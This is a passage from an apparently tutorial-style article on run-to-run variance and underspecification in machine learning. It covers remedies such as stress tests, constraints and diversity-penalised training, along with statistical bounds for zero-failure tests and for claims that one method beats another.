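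This works only for the behaviour that the developer tests. Scores on different stress tests are often weakly related, so the model that scores best on one may still fail another. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend designing tests around the requirements of the application instead of using standard benchmarks. Each test should check a *contract*, an explicit statement of expected behaviour that the model's outputs could disprove. The best score is also likely to include some luck, so the developer needs fresh test items to estimate how well the chosen model performs.

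### Broader data and added constraints

New training data reduce across-run variance when they rule out some of the solutions the old data allowed. In the two-weight model, one example with unequal features does this.

The same applies to data from several sources, such as different hospitals. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that when misleading features behave the same way in every source, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are reliable. Its theory predicts that a few varied sources can be more informative than many similar ones. The speech study described earlier fits this prediction, because more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed, but more recordings of the same kind did not.

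Adding a new source can also create a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) proves that a lack of variety within each data set and large differences between data sets can each cause models to rely on irrelevant features. If one laboratory films a robot opening drawers in a white room and another films it stacking cups in a brown room, a model trained on both can use the colour of the wall to decide what to do. In medical imaging, *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) found that adding images from a new scanner may not always make a model more robust.

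Constraints narrow the set of solutions by using knowledge that the data don't contain. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 people treated for prostate cancer. Doctors expect predicted survival not to rise as the cancer stage increases if all else is equal. Two kinds of model trained on the same data both broke this rule in different ways.

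The researchers surveyed doctors about which features should affect survival in only one direction, then built the answers into the training of a model based on decision trees. The model predicted no worse, which is what one would expect if the problem was underspecification. The rule doesn't set how much survival should fall with each stage, so runs can still differ on that. If the doctors are wrong about a rule, every run will make the same mistake.

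### Training models to rely on different features

A developer may not know which solutions are consistent with the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, look for these solutions by training several models together and penalizing models that rely on the same features.

Their method uses each model's *input gradient*, which measures how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For every pair of models, training adds a penalty of

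cos²(g₁, g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the models' gradients on the same example. The penalty is 1 when the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles.

In the two-weight model, the input gradient is (w₁, w₂). Two copies with weights (0.5, 0.5) have a penalty of 1. Models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a penalty of 0 and fit the training data just as well, as do models with weights (2, −1) and (⅓, ⅔). Minimizing the penalty therefore produces models that differ, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is right.

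With images, models can avoid the penalty by each relying on a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled images, ideally of the kind the model will be used on, to learn which changes occur naturally, and add a second penalty for responding to other changes. They then remove both penalties and fine-tune each model on the parts of the input it relies on most. They can also combine the best models into one.

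The method was tested on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. During training, any one of the pictures was enough to determine the label. In each of four test sets, a different picture was the only one that determined it. An ordinary model scored 99.8% on the set where the handwritten digit determined the label but did no better than guessing on the other three, and ordinary ensembling did not help at all.

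The researchers then trained eight models with the penalties and fine-tuned them. The best model for each test set averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for models trained directly on data like each test set, so the eight models together had learned nearly all the useful information in the four pictures.

Another experiment shows that close agreement between runs can be misleading. Other researchers had trained a full network ten times to detect tumours in tissue images, and its accuracy on images from hospitals outside the training data varied widely with the seed. Teney and colleagues took one of those networks, froze its internal features and retrained only the final classifier. Ordinary retraining gave an accuracy of 68.4% on the test hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across seeds.

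When the researchers trained 12 classifiers on the same frozen features with the penalties, then fine-tuned and combined them, the best model in each set averaged 82.5%, so ordinary training had ignored useful features every time. Low variance across runs can therefore mean that a recipe always selects the same solution, even though the data allow much better ones. The two-weight model behaves this way when every run starts at (0, 0).

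The reported scores depend on picking the best model, which Teney and colleagues did using labels from the test hospitals. The best model for one set of hospitals was typically not the best for another. A small labelled sample may be enough to pick the best model, because accuracy on fewer than 1,000 images from the test hospitals had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

Memory use grows in proportion to the number of models. The penalty also can't be used to fine-tune a network that all the models share, because the network could store copies of the same feature in different places, making the models appear different when they aren't.

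Later work suggests that the approach is harder to apply to larger problems. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes a different method for finding neglected features, which worked on a simple image task but became ineffective on more complex ones. Shamsi and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the 2022 method, apply the idea of differing models to test-time adaptation. For one image classifier, average accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage was 60.6% with one adapted copy, 62.2% with a plain average of several, and 63.4% with the most successful way of making the copies differ, so averaging alone accounted for more than half of the gain.

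| Remedy | Within-model variance | Across-run variance | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | Usually falls | Can rise | Free, but doesn't correct consistent errors |
| Averaging one model's answers | Falls | Unchanged | More computation per question |
| Voting over one model's answers | Usually falls | Can rise | More computation per question |
| Averaging several runs | Falls | Falls | Several models to train and run; shared errors remain |
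| Fixing the seed | Unchanged | Hidden, not reduced | Says nothing about other seeds |
| Choosing a run by stress test | Little direct effect | Falls for the tested behaviour | Several training runs; other faults may remain |
| Broader data | Little direct effect | Falls if the data rule out some solutions | Data collection; can introduce new shortcuts |
| Added constraints | Little direct effect | Falls for the constrained behaviour | Expert knowledge; every run shares a wrong constraint |
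| Training models to differ | Little direct effect | Rises among the candidates until someone selects one | Several models, unlabelled data and a way to choose |

### Three claims and the evidence for them

A claim that a model or training method is "predictable" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint is consistent | Repeated answers from the checkpoint, with the settings of the intended use |
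| This checkpoint behaves well on new inputs | Stress tests of the checkpoint, scored for correctness |
| This recipe reliably yields such models | Stress tests of several independently trained checkpoints |

A hospital that deploys one fixed checkpoint may need only evidence that this checkpoint is consistent and behaves well on its patients. But if the supplier retrains the model every month, the hospital needs either tests of each new version or evidence about the training method. A researcher who recommends a training method to others also needs evidence about the method.

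Good stress-test results for one checkpoint are weak evidence about the training recipe. Teney and colleagues point out that when a task is underspecified, a model may do well on new inputs by accident and still fail unexpectedly later.

Testing several seeds also leaves out other sources of variation. D'Amour and colleagues note that developers make many other arbitrary choices, such as the batch size and the scheme for setting starting weights, and expect that varying these too would reveal a much wider range of models. A claim about a recipe therefore applies only to that exact recipe, and someone who changes the batch size needs to test the new recipe.

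### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each input. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a checkpoint produces 10,000 independent outputs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. This bound applies only to that checkpoint, run with the same settings on inputs from the same source as the test inputs.

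The outputs must also be independent. If the evaluator used 100 prompts and drew 100 answers to each, the test contains only 100 independent prompts. The bound on the share of prompts that the model usually gets wrong is then about 3%, a hundred times higher than it would be with 10,000 independent prompts.

The same formula applies to training runs. The developer must first define a bad run, for example as one that fails on more than 0.1% of inputs. A test of 10,000 outputs would almost certainly expose such a run, because the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 1 in 20,000. The number of runs then determines how much the developer can claim about the training recipe.

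| Runs tested, none of them bad | 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |

A high bound means that the tests alone can't rule out bad runs, not that such runs are common. Almost any recipe could produce one clean run, however many outputs the developer checks.

Pooling outputs from several training runs can hide how uncertain we are about future runs. Three clean runs with 10,000 outputs each give 30,000 outputs, which would suggest a bound of 0.01% on the failure rate. But outputs from the same run share its faults, so they are not independent evidence about the recipe. Up to 63% of future runs could still be bad.

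The formula also assumes that the developer reports every run. If a developer trains ten models, discards nine that failed and publishes only the tenth's results, a reader who treats the tenth as a random run will be badly misled. A useful report therefore includes the number of runs, the stages they shared, how the developer chose the released checkpoint and the results of every run, including the rejected ones.

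### Claims that one method is better than another

Comparing two methods is harder because the results of both vary between runs. Christodoulou and colleagues created a statistical model that estimates the chance that the higher-scoring method is actually worse. Without counting the effect of the seed, they found that this chance was above 5% in 86% of papers on medical image classification and 53% of papers on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour). Sanchez and colleagues later added the variation between runs to this model.

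For segmentation, the uncertainty in the difference between methods A and B is

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here, s is the standard deviation of a method's scores across test images, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and n is the number of images. The new terms, δ_A and δ_B, are the standard deviations between training runs.

The researchers set s to 0.197, r to 0.67 and δ to 0.01, which is one percentage point. With these values, the formula gives the lead that a method needs to keep the chance of a false claim below 5%:

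| Test images | Lead needed if runs didn't vary (points) | Lead needed with run-to-run variation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

More test images reduce only the first part of the uncertainty. Even with an unlimited test set, a method that leads by one point would be the worse one about 24% of the time. The 2.77σ rule given earlier would require a lead of 2.8 points because it uses a stricter, two-sided test. Sanchez and colleagues summarize their simulations as requiring a lead of more than three points. For classification with fewer than 300 test images, they find that even a six-point lead in accuracy isn't enough.

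Training each method five times and comparing the averages would divide the run-to-run part of the variance by five. With a very large test set, a lead of about one point would then be enough.

These thresholds depend on a rough estimate of δ from studies with 16 to 188 test images, where part of the spread between runs is test-set noise. The first part of the formula already includes that noise, so the formula probably counts some of it twice. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, although it may remain substantial for subgroups of patients. They also had to assume a typical value for r because papers usually report only overall scores. Developers could make that assumption unnecessary by publishing the result of every run on every test item.

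A claim about methods should include the δ terms. A hospital choosing between two finished checkpoints can leave them out, because the seed has already affected both models. With 1,000 suitable test images, a lead of 0.8 points would be enough to choose between the checkpoints, but not to decide which method to use to train the hospital's next model.
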